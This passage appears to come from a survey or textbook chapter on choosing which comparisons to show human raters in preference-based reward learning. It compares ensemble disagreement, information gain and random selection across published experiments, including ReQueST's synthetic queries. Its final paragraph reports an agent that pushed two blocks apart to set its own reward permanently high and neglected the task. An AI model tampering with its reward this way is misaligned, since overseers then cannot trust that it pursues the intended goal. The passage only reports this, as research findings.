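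Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, built a method around such a threshold that learns by eliminating reward functions. Each answer removes the functions that predicted the opposite choice, so a comparison is certain to remove some only if the remaining functions disagree about it.

Their score for a pair is $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of members that rate the first clip higher. This is four times the variance of the votes and equals 1 for an even split. They used 16 members and required a score above 0.75, so a pair passes only if at least 5 members favour each clip. A 5 to 11 split scores 0.86, while a 4 to 12 split scores exactly 0.75 and fails. The human's answer therefore contradicts at least 5 members, whichever clip they pick. The robot keeps generating behaviour until ten pairs have passed, and the human's answers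 to those ten make up one batch. On a simulated walking task, Xie and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, 0.5 and 0.75 and found that selecting by disagreement sped up learning.

A vote threshold needs an ensemble of reasonable size, since three members can only be unanimous or split two to one.

With elimination, a single mistaken answer permanently removes the human's true reward function. Xie and colleagues therefore allowed for a share of errors in each batch. If they allow for 20%, they keep any reward function that matches at least eight answers in a batch of ten.

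When a threshold decides which pairs to ask about, the number of questions is not known in advance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024), on language models, describes the extreme case of a zero threshold, where the algorithm asks about every pair and the number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the run. If the threshold is too high, the program may search for a long time and find nothing to ask. With language models, the members can also disagree about more than two options. In *AERO*, each member votes for the reply it scores highest among several replies to the same prompt, and the entropy of the votes measures the disagreement.

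### Why the top pairs repeat one another

In the worked round, both queries compared a belly slide with a walk. If the members had retrained after the first answer, the second pair would probably have dropped down the list before the human saw it. Mehta and Losey retrained after every human input. Shin and colleagues did the same on their mazes, but added ten answers at a time on a harder running task. Lee and colleagues collected 50 to 200 answers per session, with sessions 5,000 to 30,000 steps apart.

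The program scores each pair in a batch as if it were the only one the human would judge. Each reward model makes similar predictions for similar pairs, so those pairs have similar variances, and when one ranks at the top of the list, its near-copies rank there too. This problem is worse with walking robots because their gait repeats every second or so.

Ideally the program would score whole batches, asking how much all the answers together would reveal. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, worked out what this would take. Choosing the best 10 queries from a shortlist of 200 means comparing about $2.25\times10^{16}$ possible batches. There are several cheaper ways to spread the queries out, most of which *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) had already introduced:

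- **Medoids:** sort the shortlist into as many clusters as there are queries to ask, and take the most central query from each cluster.
- **Boundary medoids:** do the same, but only with queries on the outer edge of the shortlist, which lie further apart.
- **Successive elimination:** find the two most similar queries, discard the one with the lower score, and repeat until the right number remain.

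In the worked round, successive elimination would discard the second slide early, because it's nearly a copy of the first and scores slightly lower.

Biyik and colleagues added a method based on determinantal point processes, which are probability distributions that favour sets of dissimilar items. For a batch of two queries with scores $q_1$ and $q_2$ and similarity $s$ between 0 and 1, the simplest version of the batch score is

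$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1-s^2).$$

With the variances in the table as scores, a batch of the two slides scores $7.1\times10^{-6}$ if their similarity is 0.99. A batch of the first slide and the crawl and hop, with a similarity of 0.1, scores $4.5\times10^{-5}$, about six times as much, even though the crawl and hop had only a third of the second slide's variance.

Biyik and colleagues compared these methods on five simulated tasks, with 100 invented reward functions per task and a simulated teacher that never made mistakes. The determinantal method came first on four tasks and successive elimination on the fifth. Taking the top-scoring queries came last overall. *APReL* (2021), a library that packages most of these methods, likewise describes that approach as needing little computation but selecting redundant queries.

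This result probably overstates the problem for the 2017 procedure, which also takes the highest-scoring pairs. Biyik and colleagues chose 10 queries from 500,000 candidates, so there were many near-copies of the best query to fill the batch. The 2017 procedure takes the top tenth of a small random pool, which admits a much wider range of pairs. A larger pool yields pairs with higher scores but increases the need for a diversity step.

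Diversity is also harder to measure with deep reward models. Biyik and colleagues assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as speed and heading, so the distance between two queries is easy to define. Lee and colleagues had no such features, so they joined the raw states of both clips in a query into one list of numbers. They then picked queries that were far apart, either from all the candidates or from those with the highest disagreement. By that measure, two clips of the same stride count as far apart if one starts half a step later.

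It is hard to use the ensemble for this. With three equally credible members, the answers to a batch can provide at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits of information about which member is right. A few good queries provide most of that, after which every further query looks worthless, however different it is. Biyik and colleagues avoided this limit by sampling 1,000 reward functions, which is practical when each is a handful of feature weights but not when each is a neural network.

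### What should the score measure?

Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and reported that it made performance worse on some tasks. It uses three networks to approximate all the reward functions that fit the human answers, and the spread of the networks' predictions to approximate how useful a question would be.

Information gain, another name for mutual information, improves on the second approximation because it accounts for noise in the human's choices. In practice the improvement is hard to see. Shin and colleagues used ensembles to compare information gain with disagreement, measured as the variance of the votes, on 16 datasets. Disagreement led to better final behaviour on ten and information gain on six, with only three runs of each. However, their simulated teacher never made mistakes, so there was no noise to account for.

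Neither rule takes account of what the robot will do with the answer. Christiano and colleagues said that the ideal would be the expected value of information, which is the improvement in behaviour that an answer should bring. In symbols, for a query $q$ with possible answers $y$,

$$\mathrm{VOI}(q)=\sum_y P(y\mid q)\,\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[V(\pi)\mid q,y\big]-\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[V(\pi)\big],$$

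where $V(\pi)$ is the true total reward of policy $\pi$, and the expectation runs over the reward functions that are still plausible. The first term is the expected reward of the best policy chosen after hearing the answer, and the second is that of the best policy chosen without it.

Suppose a robot must choose between a walk and a jog. Under three equally credible reward models, the jog scores 2 points above the walk, 1 point below it and 0.5 points below it. The jog is 0.17 points ahead on average, so without further advice the robot should jog. With a reliable answer from the human, it would jog only if the jog is better, which gives an expected lead over the walk of 0.67 points (2 points in a third of the cases and none in the rest). The value of the query is the difference between these two averages, 0.5 points.

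Now take two ways of falling over, where two members put the first fall 3 points ahead and the other puts it 3 points behind. The variance of the predictions is 0.182, against 0.071 for the walk and the jog, and the information gain is about three times as high. Yet the value of asking is zero, since the robot will avoid both falls whatever the human says. (This assumes that the answer doesn't change the scores for walking. It might, if it showed that the human cares about torso height, say.)

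The value of information is slow to compute. For each candidate comparison and each possible answer, the program would have to refit the reward model and then train a new policy. Christiano and colleagues needed about a day to train on an Atari game, so scoring 1,000 candidates this way would take their machine more than five years.

Methods that need less computation serve the same goal by keeping good behaviour in the comparison. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) draws a plausible score for each of several candidate replies and selects the reply with the highest score. In one of its two modes, it then pairs that reply with the candidate against which its chance of winning is most uncertain. Two terrible replies are therefore unlikely to be compared with each other. Drawing candidates from recent behaviour has a similar effect,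 because it removes most of the falls before the ranking begins.

### What selection costs

Most of the extra computation goes into the ensemble. Three members take three times as much reward-model training as one, and the 16 used by Xie and colleagues take 16 times as much, although the members can train in parallel. If the robot's reward is the average of the members' scores, every step of the robot's training also needs an output from each member. PEBBLE, the algorithm that Lee and colleagues used for most of their experiments, also rescores all of the robot's past experience whenever the reward model changes, so frequent retraining takes a lot of computation.

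Scoring the candidates adds much less computation. In the Atari experiments, three ensemble members scored ten candidate pairs for each of 5,500 queries. With two 25-step clips per pair, that comes to about 8 million reward calculations. Rewarding the agent over 50 million steps took 150 million, so selection added roughly 5%. Even ranking every possible pair takes little computation, because each member needs to score each clip only once. A thousand clips form almost 500,000 pairs, but once the clips are scored, comparing the pairs takes little more than subtraction.

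More elaborate selection methods can keep the rater waiting. When Biyik and colleagues generated queries one at a time, each took 36 to 146 seconds, compared with about 3 seconds per query in batches of ten. The one-at-a-time method was slower partly because it designed new clips instead of choosing from a list. Still, raters in the 2017 experiments took only 3 to 5 seconds to answer, so even a 36-second wait would leave a rater idle most of the time.

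Random selection avoids nearly all of this. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several teachers with different preferences, selects comparisons at random by default, partly because doing so needs no uncertainty estimates, candidate pool or extra passes through the network. Whether selecting by disagreement is worth the extra work depends on the price of labels. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run took about $25 of computing and, at the US minimum wage, about $36 of labour for 5,000 labels. Halving the number of labels would therefore save about $18 in labour per run.

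## Does it beat choosing comparisons at random?

Choosing comparisons by reward-model disagreement sometimes beats choosing them at random, but reviewers of the literature differ on how often. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, criteria such as variance and entropy often seem to do better than random selection. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* observes that carefully designed schemes often beat random selection only marginally. Both readings are fair because the result depends on the task, the pool of candidate pairs and the teacher.

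A clean test changes only the rule for choosing pairs. It keeps the number of labels, the ensemble and the agent's learning algorithm the same, and measures how much true reward the trained agents earn. Few experiments do this. Many papers compare whole systems that differ in several ways, and some compare a new selection rule with disagreement but not with random selection.

### The 2017 test

Christiano and colleagues ran a fairly clean test. They retrained their agents with one component removed at a time. One version chose pairs at random instead of by disagreement but still used the ensemble's average as the reward, so any difference in the results came from the choice of pairs. Another version used a single reward model, and it also had to learn from random pairs because measuring disagreement requires more than one model. If the full method beat that version, the reason could just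 as well be that it averaged three models.

Choosing comparisons by disagreement did better than choosing at random on some tasks and worse on others. The results are learning curves without a table of scores, so it's hard to tell how large the differences were. Each robot result averages five runs with 700 labels, and each Atari result averages three runs with 5,500 labels.

A benefit would have been hard to detect on the robot tasks, because the full method nearly matched agents trained on the true reward and, with 1,400 labels, slightly outperformed them. Better comparisons can't raise an agent's score much when it is already close to the best achievable, though worse ones can still lower it. Five runs is also few, given that training on a learned reward was less stable than training on the true one.

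Christiano and colleagues put more emphasis on other design choices, such as spreading the labels over the whole run. Comparing single frames instead of clips would have taken significantly more comparisons to reach the same results.

A simulated teacher answered every query in these tests, and it always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the robot task, labels from real raters were between half as efficient as simulated labels and equally efficient, except on the four-legged "ant" robot, where they did better, apparently because the instructions asked raters to favour an upright posture. On most of the Atari games, human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. Nobody used human raters to repeat the comparison between random selection and selection by disagreement.

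### A clear win on one four-legged robot

The B-Pref benchmark of 2021 gave disagreement a much better result. Lee and colleagues compared six ways of choosing pairs:

- a random draw
- disagreement, measured as the variance of three members' probabilities
- the entropy of a single model's prediction
- coverage, which spreads the queries out
- a shortlist by disagreement, then coverage
- a shortlist by entropy, then coverage

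They tested all six methods on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged walker, with ten runs each. They scored each run by dividing the agent's return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, then averaged the middle half of the runs to limit the effect of outliers. Disagreement and entropy scored higher than the other methods. Coverage did no better than random selection and slowed the program down.

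It's a little odd that entropy did so well, since it favours near-ties whether or not the members disagree about them. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), who present another selection method in *DUO*, argue that this result wouldn't carry over to people. A close pair is hard for a human rater to judge, but a program that adds up the true rewards can compare it as easily as any other.

One of Lee and colleagues' simulated teachers calls a tie when the two clips' total true rewards differ by less than a tenth of what the robot currently earns, on average, over a clip of that length. If the robot averages 100 points per clip, for example, two clips less than 10 points apart are a tie. Disagreement and entropy drew more ties from this teacher than the other rules did, yet the agents trained with those two rules earned higher returns.

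The reward models still learn when the teacher calls a comparison a tie. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, each answer shifts a member's predicted gap between the clips in proportion to the difference between the label and the member's prediction. Suppose one member gives the first clip a 90% chance of being preferred and another gives it 10%. If the teacher prefers the first clip, the label is 1, and the shifts are proportional to 0.1 and 0.9. If the teacher calls a tie, the label is 0.5, and both shifts are proportional to 0.4. The tie corrects both members, and the total shift is 80% as large.

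On Quadruped, both learning algorithms in the benchmark did better with a teacher that declared ties than with one that always picked a winner. A teacher that skipped pairs in which neither clip showed good behaviour also helped.

This is the strongest result for disagreement in simulated control, but Lee and colleagues compared the selection rules on only one of the benchmark's four tasks. They concluded that the effects of such design decisions vary with the task. Both algorithms often did poorly when the teacher gave wrong answers, for instance by reversing one label in ten.

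### Better reward models, but not always better behaviour

Shin and colleagues tested selection on many more tasks, using fixed recordings instead of a robot that keeps practising. They first checked whether the reward matters at all, which benchmark users tend to take for granted. They trained agents on 17 standard datasets with the true reward, then again with every reward set to zero or to the dataset's average.

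On many datasets the agents hardly suffered. With recordings of a one-legged hopping robot of medium skill, agents scored 1,152 with the true reward and 1,193 with a constant one. The reason lies in the learning algorithm, advantage-weighted regression, which imitates recorded actions and gives each one the weight

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right),$$

where the advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much better than expected the action turned out, and $\beta$ is a constant. If all rewards are zero, every advantage is zero and every weight is 1, so the agent simply copies the recordings. When the recordings show competent behaviour, copying is enough, and no choice of comparisons can make much difference.

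Only five datasets passed the check, meaning that uninformative rewards reduced performance by at least about a fifth of what was achievable. On these, a score of 100 matches an agent trained on the true reward, and 0 matches a policy that acts at random. Each cell of the table gives the result for random selection first, then the result for disagreement.

| Task | Score, mean of three runs | Score, weighted towards the middle run | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
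|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 / 93.5 | 89.5 / 96.2 | 86.7% / 91.6% |
| Medium maze | 71.6 / 86.4 | 90.6 / 91.4 | 68.6% / 78.3% |
| Two-legged runner | 96.1 / 113.7 | 99.3 / 101.6 | 87.3% / 94.2% |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 / 89.0 | – | 84.1% / 88.1% |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 79.6 / 105.0 | 75.2 / 138.5 | 97.8% / 98.6% |

On mean scores, choosing comparisons by disagreement beat random selection on four tasks and lost on one, merging traffic. Shin and colleagues write in their discussion that it won on all five, but their own figures show otherwise. The wins on the mazes and the runner look fragile. Giving most weight to the middle run cuts the lead from 14.8 points to 0.8 on the medium maze and from 17.6 to 2.3 on the runner.

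Disagreement also scored higher than random choice on 10 of the 11 other datasets, for a total of 14 out of 16. But the reward made little difference on those 11, so their results are weak evidence that disagreement chooses better comparisons. The largest lead of all, 72 points, came from expert recordings of the runner, where a constant reward had worked at least as well as the true one. Better comparisons are therefore unlikely to explain that lead, which more likely reflects how much an average of three runs can vary by chance.

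When Shin and colleagues switched the learning algorithm to conservative Q-learning, choosing comparisons by disagreement scored lower than choosing them at random on both mazes (54.8 against 87.0, and 33.1 against 41.1). Information gain, calculated from the same kind of ensemble, scored 100.4 and 115.4. Shin and colleagues suspected a complex interaction between the choice of comparisons and the way the agent learns, but noise is at least as good an explanation.

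The results in the last column of the table are much more consistent. Choosing pairs by disagreement produced the more accurate reward model on every task, including merging traffic, where the agent's behaviour got worse. This method seems to make the reward model better at predicting which clips people prefer, but how much the agent gains from that is less certain.

The pilot study with six people also found no clear advantage for disagreement. On the medium maze, Shin and colleagues trained agents on 15 of each person's 100 labels, chosen either at random or by disagreement. The average raw score was 119.8 with random selection and 117.3 with disagreement, against 134.6 for the true reward. Random selection was ahead for four of the six people. The small pools may partly explain this, but even with all 600 pairs to choose from, disagreement only matched random selection, at 122.6 to 122.5.

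### Questions about behaviour the robot has given up

A more accurate reward model may fail to produce a better agent because it has become more accurate about situations the agent no longer encounters. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a dot that learns to cross a square from eight comparisons in total. Random selection and selection by disagreement both drew on all of the dot's past experience, and typically picked clips from places it no longer visited. The dot learned the route much faster when the clips came only from its recent experience.

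A bound on the agent's errors makes the point more general. Let $Q^\pi_r$ be the true long-run value of an action under policy $\pi$, and let $\hat Q^\pi_{\hat r}$ be the agent's estimate of it from the learned reward $\hat r$. Averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits, the gap between them satisfies

$$\big\|Q^\pi_r-\hat Q^\pi_{\hat r}\big\|_{d^\pi}\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha .$$

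Here $\epsilon$ is the average reward error over those same visits, $\alpha$ is the error the agent adds when it estimates long-run values, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. An error of $\epsilon$ at each step adds up to $\epsilon(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, an average reward error of 0.01 can distort the long-run value by as much as 1. Reward errors in places the policy never visits don't appear in the bound.

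The remedy is to compare only clips from recent recordings, usually the last ten. The full method, QPA, picks pairs at random from these and uses one reward model instead of three. PEBBLE used disagreement to rank pairs from a larger store of past behaviour. QPA beat it in all 15 combinations of task and label budget, with five runs each. On a walking task with 100 labels, for example, QPA scored 803 and PEBBLE 389, while an agent given the true reward scored 949.

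Selection accounts for only part of those numbers, because QPA also makes the agent practise more on recent experience and cuts every labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs to get more training data. In a separate experiment on three tasks, changing only the selection rule still improved results considerably. Random selection can therefore beat a more sophisticated ranking if it draws from a better pool of comparisons.

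The researchers also tried taking 20% or 50% of the queries from the robot's whole history, hoping to find high-reward behaviour there, but performance fell. A store of recent clips can be too small to offer enough contrast.

An agent that learns only about recent behaviour may misjudge actions it rarely takes, and it has to judge those actions to improve. The bound covers only how well the agent judges its current policy. New labels can correct the agent's judgments of rare actions, but only while people keep supplying them. On some difficult tasks, QPA agents at first learned faster than agents with the true reward, then stopped improving once the labels ran out.

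Misalignment can't explain why choosing comparisons by disagreement hurt some of the agents in 2017. Those agents learned only from current experience, and their candidate pairs came from the same experience, so the clips weren't stale.

### Pairs that a human can't tell apart

The other proposed explanation is that people make more mistakes on the comparisons that disagreement selects. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of clips and checked their choices against the true reward. The closer the two clips were in true reward, the more often people chose wrongly. Mu and colleagues argue that selecting pairs by disagreement favours close ones.

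The argument assumes that every reward model estimates each clip's total reward with the same amount of random error around the true value. An error in the gap between two totals changes the predicted preference most near a tie, where the Bradley-Terry curve is steepest. Suppose three models' estimates of the gap are one point too low, exactly right and one point too high. If the true gap is 0, they predict 27%, 50% and 73%, and the variance is 0.036. If the true gap is 4, they predict 95.3%, 98.2% and 99.3%, and the variance is 0.0003. The errors are the same in both cases, but the variance is about 120 times as large for the tie.

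Mu and colleagues give an approximate formula for the general case. With $\Delta$ for the true gap and $t$ for a constant greater than 1 that grows with the members' error,

$$\mathrm{Var}\approx \mu(1-\mu)\Big(1-\frac1t\Big),\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/t}},$$

which is largest when $\Delta=0$ and shrinks steadily as the gap widens.

This is consistent with the earlier result that selecting by disagreement skips pairs on which every member predicts 50%. In that case, the members have already learned that the clips are tied. Here they haven't, so their uncertainty is epistemic and a reliable answer would reduce it, but a person can't reliably judge between two nearly identical clips.

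The argument depends heavily on the assumption of equal error, however. A reward model should make larger errors on unfamiliar behaviour than on a stride it has scored many times, and the purpose of measuring disagreement is to find unfamiliar behaviour. When errors differ from clip to clip, a pair with a wide true gap can still have the highest variance. The argument applies best late in training, when the robot does much the same thing in every clip.

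S-EPOA tries to make the pairs easier to judge. Before any labelling, the robot practises a range of distinct behaviours, which the method calls skills. The program then estimates the return $R(z)$ that each skill $z$ would earn under the current reward model, and scores a pair of clips from skills $z_0$ and $z_1$ by

$$\big(1+|R(z_0)-R(z_1)|\big)\,\big(1+\mathrm{Var}\big),$$

with both the difference and the variance rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A pair with the highest disagreement but no difference in expected return scores 2. One that is halfway up both scales gets 2.25, so it goes to the human first.

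To test this, Mu and colleagues built a simulated teacher that flips a coin when two clips come from recordings with similar total returns. At the highest of three noise settings, two returns count as similar if they differ by less than 30% of the robot's recent average return. At that setting, only 24% to 36% of the pairs chosen by disagreement got a real answer rather than a coin flip, depending on the task. S-EPOA's rule raised that share from 24% to 46% on a running task with a two-legged walker, but by only two or three percentage points on the two four-legged tasks.

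On most of the tasks, S-EPOA beat three methods that select by disagreement. However, these figures don't include the share of coin flips under random selection, so we can't tell whether disagreement picks harder pairs than chance would. The teacher is also quite severe. It compares the returns of the whole recordings the clips came from, so once a robot performs consistently, nearly every pair becomes a coin flip, even if one clip contains an obvious stumble. S-EPOA also learned faster with a teacher that never made mistakes, so easier questions can't fully explain its advantage.

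The tie-calling teacher in B-Pref and the coin-flipping teacher in S-EPOA respond to much the same situation, two clips of nearly equal merit. Choosing comparisons by disagreement did better than choosing at random with the tie-calling teacher, but agents that relied on disagreement were unstable and sometimes failed with the coin-flipping one. Letting raters call a tie, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, may therefore be an easy way to fix much of the problem.

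Confusing pairs can't explain why choosing comparisons by disagreement hurt performance in the 2017 test, because the teacher there made no mistakes. Stale clips can't explain it either. The remaining explanation is that three networks give only a crude estimate of uncertainty.

### Combining the remedies

Feng and colleagues' method, DUO, addresses stale clips, near-ties, and the redundancy of asking about many similar pairs at once. It narrows the pool in three steps.

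DUO first favours behaviour that the current policy would be likely to produce. For each stored recording, it adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the current policy gives to the recorded actions, then calculates how many standard deviations the total is above or below the average. It never selects recordings below the average, and it selects the others with probability proportional to their distance above it. For example, it would draw three recordings at 1.5, 0.5 and −2 standard deviations with probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%. An old recording can still qualify if the robot would act the same way today, whereas a rule based on age alone would exclude it.

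Next, DUO discards every pair on which all the members favour the same clip, and ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability. A pair with predictions of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 scores 0.8. Feng and colleagues prefer this gap to the variance or mutual information because those may need a large ensemble to be accurate. With only three members, the choice between the gap and the variance hardly matters. The variance always lies between 17% and 22% of the squared gap, so the two measures rank most pairs the same way.

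The last step removes near-duplicates. DUO represents each pair by the difference in predicted reward between its clips at each time step, groups similar pairs into clusters and selects the pair nearest the centre of each cluster for human judgement. It sets the number of clusters from the data, so a repetitive batch leads to fewer questions. This measure ignores differences in posture that don't affect the reward, unlike the distance between raw states that Lee and colleagues used for coverage.

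On a range of walking and manipulation tasks, DUO outperformed earlier methods with the same number of labels or fewer. Each of its three steps helped on its own, and together they helped more than their separate gains would suggest. DUO also still performed well when the simulated teachers made mistakes. These results are good evidence that disagreement works better as one filter among several than as the only criterion. They are weaker evidence about the value of disagreement itself, because the earlier methods mostly used some form of uncertainty too.

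In other settings, it is still hard to do much better than random selection. With LEMUR, the method for learning from several teachers, uniform sampling recovered most of the return, although the selector it was compared with used entropy rather than ensemble disagreement. For language models, Gleave and Irving found that choosing comparisons with an ensemble did no better than choosing them at random.

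### When is a gain likely?

The advantage over random selection depends on the number of labels. For the two-legged runner, Shin and colleagues started the ensemble with 25, 50 or 100 random pairs before selection began. Selecting by disagreement beat random selection in all three cases, with the largest lead at 50. They suggest that 25 pairs were too few for the members' disagreements to be informative, and that 100 were enough to train a good reward model without any selection.

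Disagreement's lead over random selection was also larger when rounds were smaller. With 5 new labels per round, disagreement scored 31.1 and random selection 10.0. With 10, the scores were 41.6 and 34.2. Smaller rounds leave less room for near-duplicates, but they also mean fewer labels in total, and this experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

The results for recent clips follow a similar pattern. On the walking task, QPA's lead over PEBBLE fell from 467 points with 60 labels to 292 with 150. On a task in which a humanoid robot has to stand up, 5,000 labels were too few for either method. QPA scored 79 and PEBBLE 28, while an agent given the true reward scored 503. Choosing comparisons well helps most when labels are scarce but sufficient for the robot to learn something.

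For disagreement to beat random choice, the reward must also affect what the agent does, and anyone can check this before paying for labels. Shin and colleagues' test replaces the true reward with a constant and takes one extra training run. It would have ruled out most of the datasets they started with.

The gains are much less certain with human raters. Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated teachers, which answer hard questions as quickly as easy ones. People take longer over clips they find confusing, so collecting 700 labels on selected pairs may take longer than collecting 700 on random pairs. People also make more mistakes on close pairs. If raters could judge 60% of random pairs but only 30% of selected ones, each answer on a selected pair would have to improve the reward model twice as much to match random choice, even before counting the harm done by wrong answers.

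Only a few of the experiments trained agents on human labels. The six-person pilot was the only one of these to compare disagreement directly with random selection, and disagreement didn't help. In a run from *Query-Policy Misalignment* that used 100 labels from two people, QPA learned a running task notably faster than PEBBLE. That supports choosing recent clips, but not choosing clips by disagreement.

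The same experiment also showed that a simulated teacher's preferences can differ from people's. The scripted teacher for the running task scores only forward speed, so it ranked a clip of the robot sliding on its back above one of the robot standing still. Human raters would typically prefer the standing robot, and the agent trained on their answers moved more naturally. Nearly every comparison between disagreement and random selection uses a scripted reward both to answer the queries and to grade the result. A selection rule can therefore do very well on such a test and still miss behaviour that people would have objected to.

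## Can disagreement be used to seek out behaviour worth asking about?

A selection rule can only choose among clips that already exist. If a robot has never tried to hop, humans have no clips of hopping to judge, so they can't settle the reward models' disagreement about it. Some methods use a simulator to generate behaviour the robot hasn't tried, then show clips of it to the human. Others add the disagreement to the robot's reward, so that the robot produces the missing behaviour itself.

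### Inventing clips for a human to judge

ReQueST, the method from Reddy and colleagues whose name stands for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization", works like this:

1. Record an agent taking random actions in the training environment, and fit a generative model to the recordings. The model gives probabilities for the starting state and for the state that follows each action, so it can produce new trajectories and measure how plausible any trajectory is.
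2. Label a few imperfect demonstrations as the first training data for an ensemble of four reward models. Each member classifies a transition as good, neutral or unsafe, and each class has a fixed reward (1, 0 and −10 in one experiment).
3. Synthesise four trajectories, one for each of four acquisition functions.
4. Ask the user to label every transition in them, then retrain all four members on all the labels so far.
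5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the user is satisfied with the reward model, then deploy an agent that plans its actions with the learned rewards.

The members start from different random weights but train on identical labels.

One acquisition function maximises disagreement, using the average KL divergence described earlier. Another maximises predicted reward, to find behaviour that the ensemble wrongly scores highly before an agent can exploit the mistake. A third minimises predicted reward, which adds examples of unsafe behaviour that a reward-seeking agent would rarely produce. The last maximises distance from the behaviour the user has already labelled, regardless of predicted reward. Reddy and colleagues included distance because a neural network's uncertainty is hard to estimate, particularly early in training.

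To synthesise a trajectory $\tau$, an optimiser adjusts its states and actions to maximise

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ is the acquisition function, $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the generative model, and $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. Suppose one imagined clip has a disagreement of 0.40 and a log-probability of −25, while a more ordinary clip has 0.25 and −5. With $\lambda=0$ the strange clip wins. With $\lambda=0.01$ the scores are 0.15 and 0.20, so the user sees the ordinary one.

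### Learning about a trap without falling into it

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users in three domains, and in two of them they deliberately made the test unlike the training:

- In digit recognition, the training environment showed only the handwritten digits 5 to 9, and the test showed only 0 to 4.
- In navigation, a point had to cross a square to reach a goal region in the lower left without entering a trap in the upper right. It started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner during the test, where the trap stood in its way.
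- In Car Racing, a video game that the agent sees as images, training and test were the same.

The competing methods asked the user to label real trajectories from the training environment. One generated these with an agent that maximised the current learned reward, much as Christiano and colleagues did, and the other used random actions. In the navigation task, neither went near the trap often enough to learn about it. Their reward models recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time in the test. ReQueST's reward model recognised all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap in the test. It also never entered the trap during training, because every query was imaginary.

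The experiment was set up to favour this result, though. Each navigation query was a single jump from the starting corner to any point in the square, with $\lambda=0$, so the optimiser could place the agent inside the trap even though no real move would take it there. Reddy and colleagues also wrote the rules of motion by hand instead of learning them, and they describe the set-up as a sanity check. In digit recognition, the generative model was trained on all ten digits, so ReQueST could generate digits that the competing methods could not show.

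When Reddy and colleagues removed the shift from these two domains by testing in the training environment, ReQueST did no better than the competing methods and sometimes did worse. Real trajectories are better training data if they come from the same situations the agent will face later. In Car Racing, however, ReQueST outperformed them even without a shift, mostly because the real trajectories lacked variety and rarely showed the car leaving the road.

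In another comparison, the competing method drew random trajectories from the generative model, so its queries could also include the trap. ReQueST still needed fewer labels in digit recognition and navigation, and it did much better in Car Racing. Random queries across the whole square would eventually find the trap, so much of the 75% failure rate came from being unable to query it. A good acquisition function reduces the number of labels needed.

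### Which of the four queries helped?

Disagreement was one of the four acquisition functions, so ReQueST's success doesn't by itself show that disagreement is useful. Reddy and colleagues removed each function in turn and repeated the experiments, with three random seeds each.

Removing the disagreement queries made results worse in digit recognition and navigation, and in navigation no other removal did any harm. In Car Racing, removing the low-reward queries hurt most, because unsafe states rarely appear without a deliberate search for them. Reddy and colleagues suggest that disagreement queries help in domains where the ensemble can estimate its uncertainty accurately, and racing from images may be too complex for that.

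Distance from the labelled data had mixed effects. In digit recognition, these queries helped at first but later wasted labels. The optimiser kept producing grainy versions of the same few digits, which were far from the training data by the chosen measure but looked much the same to the eye. (High-reward and low-reward queries make no sense for a single classification, so ReQueST didn't use them on digits.)

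In the navigation task, disagreement queries gathered along the edges of the goal and the trap after the first few rounds. The reward models already agreed about the middle of each region, and they learned the regions' exact shapes from labels near the edges.

High-reward queries exposed a different kind of error. The demonstrations moved up and to the right through neutral territory and ended in the goal, so the reward model at first predicted even higher reward further up and to the right, past the goal. The first high-reward queries were in the far upper right corner, and the error disappeared after the user labelled them neutral. The reward models trained on real trajectories still had this error at the end.

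Disagreement may not expose such an error, because four reward models trained on the same demonstrations can all extrapolate in the same direction. Yet removing the high-reward queries did no harm in the navigation task, probably because the distance queries also ended up in the corners of the square and received the same labels.

Synthetic queries also help the user decide when to stop labelling. If the user can easily judge the clips on which the reward models disagree most, the models can still learn from more labels, but if the user finds those clips ambiguous, more labels will help much less.

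### From simulated users to people

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with paid contractors instead of simulated users. The agent saw a three-dimensional arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, it could fall off the edge. In another, the distance between two blocks encoded its reward, and it had to avoid touching them.

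The synthetic queries in this follow-up only maximised or minimised predicted reward, so it doesn't test disagreement. It does show how much human work inventing clips can involve. Contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring the arenas, which produced about 10 million frames for training the simulator. Labelling took another 10 hours. Contractors spent about 90 seconds on each clip, drawing a curve to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. There were 500 clips of random behaviour and 200 optimised ones, half for high reward and half for low.

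In the arena with the edge, training ReQueST's agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All of ReQueST's falls in training were mistakes by contractors while they explored. ReQueST's agent ate two apples on average, compared with three for the ordinary agent and one for random actions. In the arena with the blocks, ReQueST was the only method that could do the task. The ordinary agent pushed the blocks apart to set its own reward permanently high and barely ate any apples.

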